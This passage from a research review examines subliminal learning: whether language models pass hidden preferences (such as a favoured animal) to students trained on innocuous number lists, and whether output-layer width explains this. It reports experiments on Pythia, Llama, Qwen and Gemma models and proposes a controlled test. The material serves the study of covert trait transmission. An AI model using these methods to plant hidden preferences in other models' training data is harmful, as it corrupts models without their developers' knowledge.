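| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 0.019 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

The forced minimum falls by two-thirds from the top of the table to the bottom, but leakage is much higher at the bottom. The comparison tokens did not rise measurably at any model size, so the result is not explained by larger models making more confident predictions in general.

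Madl describes a rise followed by a plateau. The rise is a single jump between 70M and 410M, and Pythia-70M is the only model in the table whose output layer collapsed during training, so its low leakage may have little to do with width. From 410M upwards there is no clear trend. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width but differ by 0.13, nearly as much as the largest difference among these five models.

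But the teachers were not equally strong. Madl stopped training each one when its probability for the favoured token reached at least 0.20, but larger models overshot this target by more, and the final probability rose from 0.29 to 0.55 across the model sizes. He points out that Pythia-6.9B had the strongest teacher but leaked less than Pythia-1.4B, so stronger teachers cannot explain the plateau. This result is also compatible with a modest decline in leakage at equal teacher strength, which the larger models' stronger teachers could have hidden.

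Two other model families also show no decline. In Qwen3.5, leakage was 0.79 at 0.8 billion parameters and stayed about the same up to 4 billion. In Gemma 3, it rose with model size across three models, starting from 0.0006 at 270 million parameters. The smallest Gemma has the fewest coordinates per token of any model Madl tested, and it leaked the least.

The difference between the two families is also evidence against width as the main influence. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-1B have similar widths and similar ratios of width to vocabulary size (0.0041 and 0.0044), but leakage was 0.79 in Qwen and 0.02 in Gemma, a 40-fold difference. Part of this gap may come from the Gemma teacher, which stopped at 0.19, just short of the target. Madl suggests that a model's general capability matters more than the width of its output layer, though he cannot separate the two cleanly.

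He also repeated the edit that removes the overlap between the favoured token's output vector and its neighbours on Pythia-6.9B. Leakage fell from 0.54 to 0.0000004. Removing a random space of the same size left it at 0.54, and perplexity did not change. He tested only one favoured token because each run at this size takes a lot of compute. As before, the edit also shortens the vector. But when he kept the trained student fixed and substituted other output vectors, those without overlap produced no leakage, while the original produced 0.50.

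Overlap therefore still carries preferences at a width of 4,096, which forces very little overlap. Madl acknowledges that his measurements contradict the simplest prediction of the bottleneck explanation, that leakage should fade as models get wider.

Madl also tried to stop leakage without knowing which token was favoured, by making the singular values of the output matrix more equal, which brings the vectors' overlap closer to the forced minimum. Perplexity rose from about 26 to more than 40,000 before leakage fell. The model evidently depended on its learned geometry, although the test was severe because the layers below could not adjust to the new output vectors.

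### Number prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 70B

Velmurugan's comparison of two Llama models gives some evidence in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-70B has twice the width of the 8B model and the same vocabulary, which lowers the forced root-mean-square cosine from 0.015 to 0.011. He measured three correlations across the 1,110 numbers and averaged each over 18 animals:

| Correlation | 8B | 70B | Change, with 95% interval |
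|---|---|---|---|
| Output-vector cosine and the animal's probability after a number prompt | 0.188 | 0.108 | −0.080 (−0.127 to −0.035) |
| The same, minus the average when using other animals' output vectors | 0.155 | 0.046 | −0.109 (−0.164 to −0.060) |
| A number's probability after an animal prompt and the animal's after a number prompt | 0.109 | 0.085 | −0.024 (−0.056 to +0.009) |

Output-vector similarity clearly predicts behaviour less well in the larger model, and the correlation fell for 14 of the 18 animals. If random overlap contributed to the effect, the correlation should fall, because doubling the width reduces the spread of random cosines by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If a given cosine had the same effect in both models and all other influences stayed equally strong, the first correlation would fall from 0.188 to about 0.13. The interval for the 70B model is 0.06 to 0.15, which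 includes that value.

This calculation predicts that the correlation specific to each animal would fall by 0.045, to about 0.11. It fell further, and the predicted change lies outside the measured interval. Something besides the spread of random cosines has probably changed, and the two models differ in much more than width. The cosine explains less than 4% of the variation between numbers in the 8B model and about 1% in the 70B model, so most of the variation is unexplained in both.

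The last row of the table concerns the token-preference effect itself, but the evidence is inconclusive because the interval includes both no change and a fall by half. All three rows also report correlations, which describe which numbers go with which animals, not how much a number prompt changes an animal's probability. The effect could therefore grow or shrink without changing the correlations.

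Velmurugan then examined where in the network the answer takes shape. He ran the model on two prompts about different numbers, a *donor* and a *recipient*. At a chosen depth, he copied the hidden state at the last position from the donor into the recipient and let the computation finish. For each animal $a$, he fitted

$$z_a(\text{patched}) = \alpha + \beta\, z_a(\text{donor}) + \gamma\, z_a(\text{recipient})$$

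where $z_a$ is the animal's logit minus the average logit of the other animals. If $\beta$ is close to 1, the copied state determines the answer.

| Share of layers already completed | $\beta$ in 8B | $\beta$ in 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| about 90% | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| about 97% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In the larger model, the state at the last position controls the answer at an earlier relative depth. The models also differ when both have eight layers left to run, with $\beta$ at 0.59 in the 8B model and 0.95 in the 70B model. All 18 animals showed the same shift. When Velmurugan shuffled the donors' scores and refitted the formula, $\beta$ stayed close to zero, so the answer depends on which state he copied.

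This doesn't rule out overlapping output vectors, because copying a state would also copy any component it had along a number's output vector. Another measurement makes overlap a less likely explanation in the 70B model. Velmurugan applied the output layer directly to the hidden states at each depth and checked how well the resulting animal logits matched the model's later behaviour. The match reached half its final value only after about 74% of the layers, although the state already controlled most of the answer halfway through. The preference therefore seems to exist first in a form that the output layer can't decode, which later layers convert, whereas a direct push along the output vector for "owl" should have appeared in the logits immediately.

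### A false association in small Qwen3 models

Comparisons between small and large models can also be misleading when their tokenizers split numbers differently. Llama-3.1 keeps a number of up to three digits whole, while Qwen3 splits it into digits. In Qwen3, the number's exact log-probability is the sum of its digits' log-probabilities, each conditional on the digits before it. Dividing that sum by the number of digits to compare short and long numbers can create an association between length and score.

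Suppose that after a prompt about owls, a one-digit number has a log-probability of −9. A three-digit number has −9 for its first digit and −2 for each of the other two, which are easier to predict, so its sum is −13 and its average is −4.3. Suppose also that a prompt about loving any three-digit number makes "owl" slightly more likely than a prompt about loving any one-digit number does. The three-digit numbers then favour owls but score lower by sum and higher by average, so the correlation is negative with sums and positive with averages, even though no number has a special connection with owls compared with others of the same length.

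In general, with $X$ as the number's score, $Y$ as the animal's score and $L$ as the number of digits,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid L)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid L],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid L]\big)$$

The first term compares numbers of the same length, and the second compares the averages for different lengths. Velmurugan's results for two Qwen3 models show how much the second can matter:

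| Scoring method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, all lengths | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Average per digit, all lengths | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Average per digit, adjusted for length | −0.049 | −0.032 |
| Sum, three-digit numbers only | −0.050 | −0.048 |

The adjusted figures show no positive association at a width of 1,024 or 2,048, although in the averages alone the association more than doubles between those widths. Comparing these figures with the 0.109 for Llama-3.1-8B does not establish that the effect appears only in wide models, because the families also differ in tokenizer, architecture and training data.

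### Why leakage and prompting can behave differently

Madl and Velmurugan studied different kinds of links between tokens. Madl's favoured tokens have close relatives, and the student learns from a teacher that makes many of those relatives more likely at once. Velmurugan's animals and numbers have no obvious reason to resemble each other, and his test involves no training. Extra width reduces the overlap between unrelated tokens, but related tokens such as "seven" and "eight" can stay similar. Leakage could therefore persist in wide models even as output-vector similarity became a poorer guide to animal–number links.

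On this reading, leakage between related tokens is not an artifact of the bottleneck, though a small part of the prompting effect might be. Width alone is not enough to produce the prompting effect, since Chauhan and Shah found it in an instruction-tuned model but hardly at all in the base model, which has nearly the same output layer.

The effect of training on number lists may depend more on model size. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the frequencies of individual numbers can carry a preference. They counted the first number in each of 10,000 answers from a biased teacher. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts, so that no number depended on the prompt or on earlier numbers. In Pythia-160M, students trained on these lists acquired 40–92% of the preference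 that the teacher's own lists transmitted, depending on the animal and the model version. In four OLMo-1B models, the share was 5–36%.

These results complicate the earlier finding, from instruction-tuned models, that shuffled lists lose most of their effect. Frequencies alone carry more of the effect in the smaller model, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. But the models come from different families, and the OLMo test covered only a preference for elephants. Frequencies could also transmit a preference by shifting the student's hidden states in lower layers, even if the output vectors for animals and numbers didn't overlap.

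Tang and colleagues also found that preferences can pass between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through number lists. In 18% of runs, far more than chance would produce, the student named the animal more often than any control student did. The median gain in those runs was 1.9 percentage points, and the largest was 44.8. Arbitrary overlaps caused by a shortage of coordinates should differ between two separately trained models of different widths, so at least part of the signal must come from something these models share.

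### The experiment that would separate width from everything else

A direct test would vary only the rank of the output layer and measure the token-preference effect at each rank. Godey and Artzi have already trained suitable models for a study of learning speed, with output-layer ranks from 32 to 4,096 on top of identical lower layers. For their vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the forced root-mean-square cosine falls from 0.18 at rank 32 to 0.015 at rank 4,096, a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 1.4 between the two Llama models.

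Leakage would be the easiest effect to measure, because the test does not require a model that follows instructions. Researchers could compare pairs of related tokens, such as "seven" and "eight", with pairs of unrelated tokens, such as an animal and a number. The coupling between unrelated tokens should fall steadily as the rank rises if the bottleneck causes it, while the coupling between related tokens should persist at full rank if training text causes it. To measure the prompting effect as well, researchers would have to give every model the same instruction training and use numbers that the tokenizer encodes as single tokens.

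Several other influences would need to stay constant:

- **Teacher strength.** Every teacher should reach the same probability for its favoured token, since overshooting complicates the Pythia comparison.
- **Numerical precision.** Storing weights in a 16-bit format during training reduced leakage from 0.51 to 0.04 in Madl's Pythia model, with no change in width.
- **Fine-tuning method.** Updating all the weights would avoid the dependence on LoRA rank. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer this way in Pythia-160M.
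- **Quality of the model.** A low-rank model predicts text worse, which could itself change the effect. Comparing it with an earlier checkpoint of the full-rank model that has the same loss would help separate the two.

A version of the experiment that takes less compute would start with a finished wide model, freeze its lower layers and train replacement output layers of different ranks, as Godey and colleagues did in 2024 to measure loss. The hidden states would then respond to a prompt in the same way at every rank, so any change in the effect would have to come from the output layer. This version cannot show what a model would learn if it were narrow from the start, so the full experiment would still be needed.

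Nobody appears to have published either version. Nief and colleagues measured animal preferences while varying the rank of the fine-tuning update, but they did not change the output layer. Madl came closest by substituting output vectors whose overlap he set by hand, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. His experiment showed that overlap affects leakage, but it could not show how much of that overlap a wider output layer would have avoided.
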